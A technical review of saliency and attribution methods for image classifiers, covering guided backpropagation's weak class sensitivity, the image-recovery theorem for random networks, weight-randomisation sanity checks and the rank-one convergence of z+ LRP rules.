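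The table shows the percentage of pixels labelled correctly and the mean IoU with the true outline. IoU is the stricter score. Guillaumin and colleagues point out that an empty outline can get a high pixel accuracy if the object is small, but its IoU is zero.

| Starting point for the outline | Network | Pixel accuracy (%) | IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaliNet (gradient) | AlexNet | 82.82 | 57.07 |
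| SaliNet (gradient) | VGG-16 | 82.45 | 56.33 |
| DeSaliNet | AlexNet | 82.31 | 55.57 |
| DeSaliNet | VGG-16 | 83.29 | 56.25 |
| DeConvNet | AlexNet | 75.85 | 48.26 |
| DeConvNet | VGG-16 | 76.52 | 48.16 |
| Blurred spot | none | 78.97 | 46.27 |
| Full method of Guillaumin and colleagues | none | 84.4 | 57.3 |

DeSaliNet came close to the full method of Guillaumin and colleagues, which also used boxes around the objects in 60,000 images and outlines from another collection. The deconvnet beat the spot by only two points of IoU and had lower pixel accuracy than the spot, as one would expect if separating the foreground depends on the forward mask.

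But the spot reached an IoU of 46.27% without any information about the individual photograph. Much of every score in the table therefore comes from GrabCut and the usual position of the objects, and DeSaliNet itself contributes something closer to the nine or ten points above the baseline. The starting guess also matters a great deal, since GrabCut scored only 24.0% when Guillaumin and colleagues started it from a window at the centre of the image.

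DeSaliNet's maps were much sharper than the gradient's but did not give better outlines. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that GrabCut works better with a diffuse map, because a map that concentrates on contours can leave holes in the middle of the object.

### Why one object per image hides the problem

These scores don't depend on whether the map explains the right class. Only 215 of the 445 test classes were among the 1,000 that the networks had learned. For the other 230, the networks had no logit for the exact class, although they may have had one for a close relative. The backward pass must often have started from a class that was not strictly correct, yet the average outline was still good. Mahendran and Vedaldi infer that the networks had learned what objects in general look like. The result also fits their replacement test, since the masks can pick out the object whichever logit the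 backward pass starts from.

Ignoring the class lowers a method's IoU only when the photograph contains more than one class. A hypothetical method that outlined every foreground object perfectly, whatever its class, would have an IoU of 1 for "dog" on a photograph of a single dog. If the photograph contained $k$ objects of equal size, each from a different class, the outlined area would be $k$ times too large for any one of them, so the IoU for each class would be $1/k$. With a dog and a cat of equal size, the same map would score 0.5 for both.

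Real methods show the same effect on the same photographs. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) used the 4,276 images to test maps for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should draw on the others. One of the methods, rollout, combines these strengths across all layers and gives the same map for every class. Its IoU was 55.42%, while Grad-CAM, which depends on the class, scored 40.82%. Yet on images with two objects of different classes, Grad-CAM was the only existing method in the comparison whose maps changed with the class. These scores can't be compared with those of 2016, because the network was different and GrabCut was not used. Grad-CAM was also at a disadvantage because it had to be adapted from convolutional networks, but the result still shows that a method with no class information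 can outscore a class-specific one on this kind of test.

Arras, Osman and Samek add in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) that the object in a classification photograph often lies near the middle and fills much of the frame, so a map can succeed with little information. They also partly defend maps that look alike for different classes. In their view, an image classifier detects all the important features in an image regardless of the class, and only the last layer combines them into separate scores, so the similarity is unsurprising. They consider maps that tell classes apart a slightly overstated goal for a network trained on single-object photographs.

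The shared features can only be part of the explanation. Grad-CAM separates the tiger cat from the boxer, and Nie and colleagues found that the gradient of VGG-16 changed with the class. The network therefore contains information that distinguishes the classes, but guided backpropagation loses most of it on the way back to the pixels.

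## The image-recovery theorem and its limits

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that a guided map hardly changes with the unit being explained. Nie and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. They proved that in a convolutional network with random weights, which has learned nothing, the guided map approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, regardless of the class being explained. They argued from this that guided backpropagation at least partly recovers the image and that its maps are unrelated to the network's decisions. The result for random networks is well supported. Its extension to trained networks is less certain, and the claim about decisions is stronger than the mathematics supports.

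### A random network with one hidden layer

The network has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by a dense layer, which connects every hidden unit to every logit. Let $x$ be the image and $p$ the number of weights in a filter. A matrix $D_j$ cuts the $j$-th patch, $y_j = D_j x$, out of the image, and its transpose $D_j^\top$ puts a patch back in its place on a blank image. With $N$ filters $w_i$ and $J$ patches, the logit for class $c$ is

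$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} v^c_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

where $v^c_{ij}$ is the output weight from filter $i$ at position $j$ to the class. Every weight in the network is an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

Guided backpropagation drops the inactive units and the negative output weights, so its map is

$$M_c = \sum_{j} D_j^\top \sum_{i} \max(v^c_{ij}, 0)\; w_i\,\mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]$$

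The inner sum has one vector per filter. If there are many filters, the sum is close to $N$ times the average vector. The output weights are independent of the filters, so one can average the two separately and multiply the results.

The output weights average zero, but the backward ReLU sets the negative half to zero and keeps the positive half, which raises the mean to $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about $0.4\sigma$. This mean is the same for every class because every class's weights come from the same distribution.

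The filters point in all directions, but the forward mask keeps only those within 90 degrees of the patch. Each of these has a mirror image that leans equally far to the other side of the patch's direction and is just as likely to occur, so on average their sideways parts cancel. Their parts along the patch are all positive and cannot cancel. The average is therefore a vector in the direction of the patch:

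$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i\,\mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]\big] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert y_j\rVert$ is the norm, or length, of the patch as a vector. Putting the two averages together gives

$$M_c \approx \frac{N\sigma^2}{2\pi}\sum_{j} D_j^\top \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

The right-hand side does not contain $c$, so all classes get approximately the same map.

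The argument depends on both masks. The gradient uses the forward mask but keeps the negative output weights, so its average is zero. The deconvnet has positive output weights but uses filters in all directions, which also average to zero. Nie and colleagues show that both maps look like random noise in this network.

### Equal patch norms

The formula divides each patch by its own norm, so it does not yet give the image. Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt, the first author of *When Explanations Lie*, for finding an error in their proof, and the corrected proof assumes that all patches have the same norm. The norm is then a constant factor, and the formula multiplies each pixel by the number of patches that contain it. Away from the borders this number is also roughly constant, so the map is proportional to $x$.

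Photographs rarely satisfy the equal-norm assumption. A patch of bright sky, for example, has a much larger norm than a patch of shadow. When the norms differ, the map is a patch-normalised image, with each patch divided by its norm. Two non-overlapping two-pixel patches with values (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so a faint texture looks as strong as a bold one. A uniform dark patch and a uniform bright patch also become identical. The result is still recognisable because the pattern within each patch survives, but it is not a faithful copy.

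This correction weakens the claim of image recovery but not the claim about classes, because the patch-normalised image is also the same for every class.

### How many filters the approximation needs

The approximation improves as filters are added. Nie and colleagues use a general result on the averages of random vectors, by which about

$$N = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{p}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

filters are enough to bring the average active filter within a distance $\epsilon$ of its expected value with high probability. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and slowly growing factors. A filter of size 3 × 3 × 3 has 27 weights, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the ratio is 2,700. They describe this as at most on the order of a thousand filters.

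The bound depends on the size of a filter, not the size of the image. A dense hidden layer connects each unit to the whole image, so for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, $p$ is 150,528 and the same ratio is about 15 million. This is why "A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations" names local connections, along with the backward ReLU, as a main cause of clear guided maps.

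Under the same assumptions, one can also estimate how closely the maps of two classes agree before $N$ becomes large. For a single patch, the expected dot product of the two maps divided by their expected squared length is

$$\frac{\pi p + N}{\pi^2 p + N}$$

and the cosine between a guided map and the patch is about $\sqrt{N/(\pi^2 p + N)}$. With 27 weights per filter, these formulas give:

| Filters | Cosine between map and patch | Cosine between the maps of two classes |
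|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The map becomes more like the image at about the same rate as it becomes less dependent on the class. The first layer of VGG-16 has only 64 filters of this size, but neighbouring patches overlap, so each pixel receives contributions from nine patches and much of the noise averages out. Replacing $N$ with $9 \times 64$ in both formulas gives a cosine of about 0.83 between the map and the image, and 0.78 between maps for different classes. A network can therefore produce a recognisable image with fewer filters than the bound requires, though the maps still differ somewhat between classes.

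### An example in two dimensions

A two-pixel patch is enough to show the effect. Let the patch point along the horizontal axis, and let three filters of length 1 point at 0, 45 and −45 degrees. All three are active. Class A has output weights (1, 1, −1) for these filters, and class B has (1, −1, 1).

| | Map for class A | Map for class B | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1.41) | (1, −1.41) | −0.33 |
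| Guided backpropagation | (1.71, 0.71) | (1.71, −0.71) | 0.71 |

For class A, the gradient adds the filters at 0 and 45 degrees and subtracts the one at −45 degrees. The subtraction shortens the map's horizontal part, which the classes share, and lengthens its vertical part, which distinguishes them. Guided backpropagation leaves out the subtraction, so the horizontal part grows from 1 to 1.71 and the vertical part halves from 1.41 to 0.71.

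Each guided map is 22.5 degrees from the patch, while each gradient is about 55 degrees from it. The two classes respond equally to the patch and differ only in whether an upward or downward tilt raises their score. Guided backpropagation still shows the direction of that tilt, but alongside a larger component unrelated to the choice between A and B. With many random filters, the tilts largely cancel while the unrelated component keeps growing.

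For a single hidden layer, part of this result holds even if the weights are not random. Every active filter is within 90 degrees of the patch, and guided backpropagation adds these filters with positive weights only. The contribution to the map at any position therefore has a positive dot product with the patch, unless it is zero, whereas a gradient's contribution can have a negative one. Two classes' guided maps could still differ greatly if each class used only one filter, since active filters at 80 and −80 degrees from the patch are 160 degrees apart. The maps are similar because they average over many filters.

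### Random convolutional and dense networks

Nie and colleagues tested the theorem on a photograph of a tabby cat. Their random convolutional network had 256 filters of size 7 × 7 × 3 with a stride of two pixels, and their random dense network had 4,096 hidden units. Of the six maps from the two networks and three methods, only the guided map from the convolutional network was recognisable. The formula above predicts a cosine with the image of about 0.83 for the convolutional network and 0.05 for the dense one. The gap is wide because about twelve patches overlap at each pixel of the convolutional network.

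They also reduced the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels and gave the dense network more units. Even when the dense network had 70,000 units, its guided map looked worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Adding max-pooling to the random convolutional network barely changed the guided backpropagation and gradient maps, but it changed the deconvnet map from noise to a recognisable cat. The largest of several ReLU outputs is usually positive, so the pooling switches mostly send the signal back to active units, approximating the forward ReLU mask that the deconvnet lacks. This explains why Springenberg and colleagues found that the deconvnet failed without switches. The approximation is imperfect because a pooling neighbourhood may contain no active units, or several, of which only one receives the signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors cause the texture-like patterns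 in deconvnet maps.

In a randomly initialised VGG-16, the guided and deconvnet maps also reproduced the photograph's fine detail, including the background, while the gradient was noise.

### The step to trained networks

The proof depends on filters pointing equally in all directions, and training breaks this symmetry. Nie and colleagues argue that recovery is therefore only partial. If the filters point in only a narrow range of directions, some patches activate none of them, and the forward mask removes those patches from the map. Nie and colleagues call the region where such patches lie a "dead zone". For example, many first-layer filters detect edges, so a patch without an edge will probably disappear. Later layers remove more patches.

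This fits the appearance of guided maps from trained networks, which keep outlines and lose much of the background. It does not explain why the maps of different classes look alike, since the remaining patches could in principle depend on the class. To explain that, Nie and colleagues plotted a histogram of the weights into each of two randomly chosen units in the first dense layer of VGG-16. The two histograms had nearly the same narrow bell shape. They infer that the guided maps of any two units in this layer are almost identical. The map for a class is then a weighted average of these maps, so the choice of class makes no difference.

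The inference from histograms to maps is the weakest step in the argument. A histogram records how often each weight occurs but not which input it belongs to. The weight vectors (1, −1, 2, −2) and (−1, 1, −2, 2) have the same histogram but point in opposite directions. Two long vectors of independent Gaussian weights have nearly the same histogram, but the cosine between them is close to 0. Setting the negative entries of both to zero raises the cosine only to $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. Averaging over many units and many later steps might still make the maps similar, as it does in the random network, but this does not follow from the histograms.

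The formula also averages the units' separate maps, whereas guided backpropagation adds the units' signals before removing negative values. Suppose two dense units send the signals (3, −2) and (−1, 4) to the layer below. Removing the negative values and then adding gives (3, 4), while adding first gives (2, 2). The difference would not matter if all units sent signals in the same direction, but that is what the histograms were supposed to show.

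Many networks have no counterpart to the first dense layer of VGG-16. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all positions and then computes the logits with a single dense layer. Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation for a network that is convolutional throughout. If the first dense layer of VGG-16 caused the class insensitivity, guided maps might be more class-specific in these designs.

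The effect does not seem to require the dense layers of VGG-16, though they may contribute to it. Nie and colleagues found that the maps from a trained ResNet-50 behaved much like those from VGG-16, apart from some grid-like texture that they tentatively attribute to the skip connections. *When Explanations Lie* compares the map for an image's true class with the map for a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs. On VGG-16, the two maps were almost identical for a group of methods that includes guided backpropagation. The paper reports the same grouping of methods on ResNet-50 when its weights were randomised.

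### Experiments on trained networks

To measure class sensitivity, Nie and colleagues drew maps for two randomly chosen logits on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and calculated the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. In the trained network, the distance was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

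This confirms at scale that guided maps hardly depend on which logit is chosen. It is weaker evidence in favor of the gradient, because gradient maps also differed greatly in the random network, where "cat" and "dog" are only names for two sets of random numbers.

Another experiment used an adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. The trained VGG-16 then labelled the panda a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same.

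The guided map still showed a panda because the image still did, as one would expect from image recovery. But the comparison changed the logit being explained as well as the image and, with it, the masks. Drawing the map for "panda" on the altered image would have separated the effects of these two changes. A map that reacts strongly to any small disturbance would also have changed, so the change in the gradient does not establish Nie and colleagues' suggestion that it marked the pixels responsible for "busby".

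In their most informative experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the first layer up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. Each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background from the guided map, up to the first layer of the fifth and last convolutional block. Loading trained weights into the later layers, including the dense layers, made almost no visible difference.

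They then did the opposite, training every layer except one:

| Layer with random weights | Guided map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | blurry |
| First layer of the third block | clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth block | clean, without the background |

The early layers therefore affect the map most. This makes the map less useful for explaining a decision, because the classes separate only in the last layer. It also weakens the argument from histograms, because if random dense layers give much the same map as trained ones, explaining the map doesn't require any special property of the trained dense weights.

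Guided backpropagation on a trained network nonetheless does more than detect edges. Nie and colleagues compared several guided maps with the output of a simple filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from the pixel itself. The results looked similar at first glance, but the filter marked intensity changes everywhere, while the guided maps left out some of the background.

### Weaker assumptions and alignment between layers

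The proof uses Gaussian weights, but it also works for any isotropic distribution of filters, meaning one in which no direction is more likely than another. Every active filter then still has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of the patch, so the sideways parts cancel as before. For example, if the filters have length 1 and uniformly random angles in a plane, the active ones average to a vector of length $2/\pi$ in the direction of the patch. The output weights need not be Gaussian either, as long as their mean after the backward ReLU is positive and the same for each class.

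Even the isotropic assumption fails for trained edge detectors, but one can calculate what replaces the image in a simple case. Suppose the filters are Gaussian with mean zero and a covariance matrix $C$, which describes how their weights vary together. The average active filter is then

$$\frac{C\,y_j}{\sqrt{2\pi\; y_j^\top C\, y_j}}$$

so the map shows the patch after $C$ has transformed it. If all filters on a two-pixel patch measure only the difference between the pixels, $C$ is proportional to

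$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a patch of (5, 3) gives a map in the direction (1, −1). The overall brightness has gone and the contrast remains, as in the outline drawings that guided backpropagation typically produces. The class is still absent from the formula.

The averaging repeats at each layer of a deeper network. A unit above a hidden layer with activations $h$ is active only if its weights have a positive dot product with $h$, and the backward ReLU gives every such unit a signal of zero or more. Any nonzero signal that arrives back at the hidden layer is therefore a combination of these units' weight vectors with nonnegative coefficients, so it also has a positive dot product with $h$. The backward signal comes to resemble the forward activations, first near the top of the network and then further down, until it reaches the image.

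Nie and colleagues leave out this effect when they extend their theorem to deep networks. They treat the signal that reaches the first hidden layer as random with mean zero, on the grounds that a single weight has little influence on whether its unit is active. That is true of each weight, but the small effects add up over all the units above. Including them can strengthen the recovery. If the backward signal at each first-layer unit were exactly proportional to that unit's activation, the average contribution of a filter would be proportional to

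$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,y_j$$

This is the patch itself, not the patch divided by its norm. In this ideal case, the network recovers the image even when the patch norms differ.

The term "negative filtering rule" covers guided backpropagation and other backward rules that filter out negative signals in this way. The others include RectGrad, which applies a stricter threshold, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a unit's score among the units below it. A more favourable interpretation than that of Nie and colleagues is that this layer-by-layer alignment means the map shows the input information the model uses to decide. Some of these methods are also insensitive to the class through a different mechanism, in which the backward pass converges on a single direction.

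The favourable interpretation, that the guided map shows information the model uses, is partly right. If a patch activates no unit in the first layer, a small change to it cannot affect any logit, and the guided map correctly leaves it out. But in a network with random weights, the backward signal also aligns with the image and the map shows nearly everything, so "information the model uses" means little more than pixels that activate some unit.

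The description is also incomplete, because the network uses evidence against a class too, and the backward ReLU removes it. Even a correct map of everything the network uses would show both the cat and the dog, so it would not explain why one scored higher.

### Whether the maps are "unrelated" to decisions

The theorem shows that a clear, recognisable guided map is no evidence that the network has learned to recognise anything. In the random network, the logit depends on the pixels in a way that looks like noise. The gradient shows this dependence, but the guided map shows a cat. The map's clarity is therefore not a sign of a good explanation in the one case where the mathematics is fully worked out.

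Nie and colleagues' own findings for trained networks count against the stronger claim that the maps are "unrelated to the network decisions". They write that trained weights control which patches have an active path to the logit, and in their experiment with partly trained networks, the background disappears as more convolutional layers are trained. Those layers compute the features the network uses to make its decision, so a map that depends on them is related to the decision, even if the relation is the same for every class.

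Guided maps that are "approximately equal" can still carry a trace of the class. In the two-dimensional example, the maps for A and B both lean towards the patch, but they tilt in opposite directions, as the gradients do. Later methods that subtract the maps of competing classes rely on these differences. The theorem implies that the differences become small relative to the shared image when a random network has many filters, but it gives no figure for a trained network.

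*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, is more careful about a closely related finding, that guided maps barely change when a network's weights are randomised. It presents this explicitly as an empirical result, not a theorem, and concludes that such a map cannot by itself support strong claims about how a particular model reasons. The same caution suits class insensitivity in trained networks, where the proof offers a plausible mechanism but most of the evidence comes from experiments.

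## Tests that randomise the network's weights

One can test any attribution method by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and seeing whether the map changes, since even a random network may produce a clear guided map. A map that stays the same cannot reveal what the network learned, however convincing it looks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to a wide range of methods. The output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using a network, resembled several kinds of attribution map, guided maps most of all.

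### Randomising from the output down

In the main version of the test, called cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues gave the output layer new random weights, then the layer below it, and so on down to the first layer. They drew a new map after each step and compared it with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others.

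The tests on ImageNet photographs used the classifier Inception v3, whose weights were randomised in 17 steps. Other tests used a small convolutional network and a network made only of dense layers, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

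They used four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations, one on the signed values and one on the absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth compared the directions of the edges in each part of the two maps. To check that high values indicated real similarity, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

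Adebayo and colleagues report that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps did not visibly change, however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided map by a Grad-CAM map, failed too. Guided backpropagation also failed on a network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays, where its map was virtually indistinguishable from that of an untrained copy.

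For some methods, the result depended on whether the rank correlation used signed or absolute values. Multiplying the gradient by the input, for example, still produced a recognisable bird after several blocks had random weights, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird's outline came from the input, and only the signs had depended on the trained weights.

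Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Its guided maps looked different from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but they still had positive scores across most of the digit, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

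On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores fell in the same high cluster as those of the two guided methods, so the conclusion that Grad-CAM passes must rest on the other evidence. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf's *When Explanations Lie* also reports that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code kept the guided maps identical when randomisation reached the early layers. Correctly computed maps do change there, which agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that a random first layer blurs the map. The bug may also explain why the dense networks showed no change, since Nie and colleagues got only noise from a random dense network. The finding that guided maps ignore the later layers still holds after the correction.

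### Edges from a single random filter

A very small network already shows why untrained weights can produce outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analysed one with a single 3 × 3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and an output that adds up all the responses. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 where the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

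The image affects this value only through which of the nine neighbouring units are active. In a uniform region they are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge only some are active, and the value changes. This happens for almost any filter, trained or random.

Every backward signal that reaches a ReLU in this network is 1, so the backward ReLU has no negative values to remove and the guided map equals the gradient.

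### Why the last layer matters for the class

Insensitivity to the last layer is more damaging than insensitivity to any other layer. Let $h$ be the activations that enter the last layer. The logit for class $c$ is

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

All classes share $h$ and every layer below it. Their logits differ only in the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$, and the constant does not affect the backward pass. The pass therefore starts from $w_c$ and continues in the same way for every class, so the map is $M_c = G(w_c)$, where $G$ is the backward pass through all the layers below the last.

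Suppose that replacing $w_c$ with a random vector $u$ hardly changes the map for "cat" or the map for "dog". Both are then close to $G(u)$, and by the triangle inequality

$$\lVert M_{\text{cat}} - M_{\text{dog}}\rVert \;\le\; \lVert M_{\text{cat}} - G(u)\rVert + \lVert G(u) - M_{\text{dog}}\rVert$$

If each distance on the right is at most 0.01, the two classes' maps are at most 0.02 apart. If the weights for "cat" and "dog" were swapped, the network would answer "dog" where it used to answer "cat", but a method that ignores the last layer would explain both answers with the same map.

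A change in the map when the last layer changes does not show that the map contains useful information about the class. A map of fresh random noise would also change.

### Three tests on three networks

Sixt and colleagues measured class sensitivity both directly and by randomising the network's weights. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers, and computed all results on 200 validation images. They tested guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and several methods that divide a score among the units of each layer, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

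The random-logit test compares true-class and random-class maps, as described earlier, and leaves the network unchanged. The weight test repeats the cascading randomisation. The third test, cosine similarity convergence, does not use classes. It places two random vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ at a late layer, propagates each back by the method's own rule, and computes the cosine between the two signals at every layer on the way down. If the cosine approaches 1, the difference between the two starting vectors has been lost. The experiment covered 1,000 such paths, with five random vectors for each image.

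| Test | Guided backpropagation and similar rules | Methods that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Random logit (VGG-16) | SSIM very close to 1 | SSIM 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Random weights (VGG-16) | SSIM close to 1, even with some convolutional layers randomised | SSIM falls |
| Cosine similarity convergence | cosine reaches at least 0.99 | no convergence |

As mentioned above, the weight test divided the methods in the same way on ResNet-50.

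In convolutional layers, the cosine test compares the two signals separately at each location. It shows whether they have the same pattern across channels, but it would miss a class difference that only made one region brighter than another. This limit matters in practice because some users of LRP apply a gradient-like rule in the dense layers and a stricter one in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the weights of VGG-16 did change the maps from this mixture, but mainly by changing the brightness of whole regions, while the detail inside each region stayed the same.

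### Why products of non-negative matrices converge

For part of this group, Sixt and colleagues proved that the information must fade. The proof concerns the z+ rule, which one standard setting of LRP uses, as do Excitation Backprop and a method called deep Taylor decomposition. Let $h_i$ be the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight into unit $j$ in the layer above, and $r_j$ the score that has arrived at unit $j$. The rule divides $r_j$ among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions:

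$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(w_{ij}h_i,\,0)}{\sum_k \max(w_{kj}h_k,\,0)}\; r_j$$

None of these fractions is negative, so for a given image each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. The whole backward pass is the product of these matrices.

A small case shows the effect. Let every layer have the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let the classes "cat" and "dog" start from the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1). Up to a factor of 3, $A$ is a z+ matrix in which each unit gives two thirds of its score to one unit below and one third to the other. The signals after each layer are the columns of $A$, $A^2$ and $A^3$:

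| Layers passed | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The part that the two signals share points along (1, 1), and each layer triples it. The difference between them points along (1, −1), and its length never changes. After three layers the difference is tiny compared with the shared part, so scaling the map for display hides it.

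In general, each column of the new product is a combination of the old columns with non-negative coefficients, so it lies between them. The cone formed by the columns therefore narrows at every step. In the limit, all columns are multiples of one vector, so the matrix has rank one and every starting signal produces the same map up to scale and sign.

Negative entries can widen the cone again. If the second layer's matrix in the example had rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the product of the two layers' matrices would have rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the signals for cat and dog would again be at right angles. The gradient's matrices contain entries of both signs, so it does not converge in this way.

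The theorem assumes an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit matrix with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks have few layers, but their matrix products converge quickly to a single direction. In simulations with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, the product of random non-negative matrices did so to machine precision after seven multiplications. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the median cosine for the z+ version of LRP was within a millionth of 1. Convolutions slow convergence because each one mixes only neighbouring locations.

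### Guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT

This proof does not cover guided backpropagation. Its backward pass uses the network's ordinary weights, including the negative ones, and sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU. Zeroing them makes the pass non-linear, so no single matrix describes its effect on every starting signal.

Guided signals converge in real networks because of the averaging over many active units described in the image-recovery proof, not because the rule itself forces them to. For example, take layers whose matrix has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), with every unit active. The signal (1, 0) becomes (2, −1), which the backward ReLU turns into (2, 0). Similarly, (0, 1) becomes (0, 2), so the two signals stay at right angles through any number of such layers. Sixt and colleagues accept the averaging explanation and describe the failure as different from that of the z+ rule.

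Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, tested whether guided maps are unaffected by any change to the top layers. On VGG-16, they compared replacing weights at random with removal, in which they set most of the weights to zero. In the dense layer, for example, they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the input units. Random replacement left the maps largely intact, but removal destroyed much of their content. They conclude that a guided map survives randomisation because random weights still align the backward signal with the forward activations. The result supports the averaging account for guided backpropagation. It is weaker evidence against the rank-one theorem, since removing most of a layer's weights can create the zero and orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes. It also does not show that the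 maps are class-specific, because removing almost the whole layer is a far larger change than choosing another class.

DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method in the comparison that passed. It explains the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a reference input, such as a blank or blurred image. It keeps positive and negative scores separate, as some versions of LRP do, but lets them affect each other. Leaving out the condition that selects units whose activation rose above the reference, the positive part at one layer is

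$$r^{+}_{l} = (W^{+})^{\top} r^{+}_{l+1} + (W^{-})^{\top} r^{-}_{l+1}$$

where $W^{+}$ and $W^{-}$ hold the positive and negative weights. The second term turns a negative score that passes through a negative weight into positive evidence. In the path with weights of −2 and −3 that guided backpropagation drops, this term supplies the missing 6.

Sixt and colleagues checked that this mixing was responsible by removing it. In the altered version, positive scores passed only through positive weights and negative scores only through negative ones. Two negative matrices multiply to a positive one, so the theorem applied to both chains, and the altered DeepLIFT converged as predicted. This result is good reason to think that discarding or isolating negative evidence causes the loss of class information. The experiment did not test whether DeepLIFT's maps fall on the right object.

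### Noise, large activations and skip connections

Critics of the weight randomisation test have shown that it can't be used to rank attribution methods and that some conclusions drawn from it were too broad. Guided backpropagation's maps are still not specific to a class, even if all these objections are accepted.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, begin with SSIM, which multiplies two factors. The first compares the average values of two patches $A$ and $B$ and is 1 if they are equal. The second compares their patterns:

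$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + C}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + C}$$

Here $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, which makes the second factor very small. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score, even though its maps would explain nothing. Gradient maps are grainy, which gives them some of the same advantage, so the gradient's pass is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

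The formula is also biased in the other direction. Two blank patches have no variance and equal means, so their SSIM is 1. Guided maps leave much of the background blank, which must explain some of their high scores. It cannot explain all of the evidence, because the cosine test does not use SSIM, and Nie and colleagues did not use it when they measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between two classes' maps.

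The second objection is that a network with random upper layers is not a wholly different network. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can respond to it either, and a correct map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. Strongly activated features also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of activations, $X_L$ and $X_S$, where every value in $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as any in $X_S$. They multiply both by random weights with mean zero. When the total from the large group is positive, the total from the small group matches or exceeds it with a probability of at most

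$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. It rises to 25% if the small group has a hundred times as many members.

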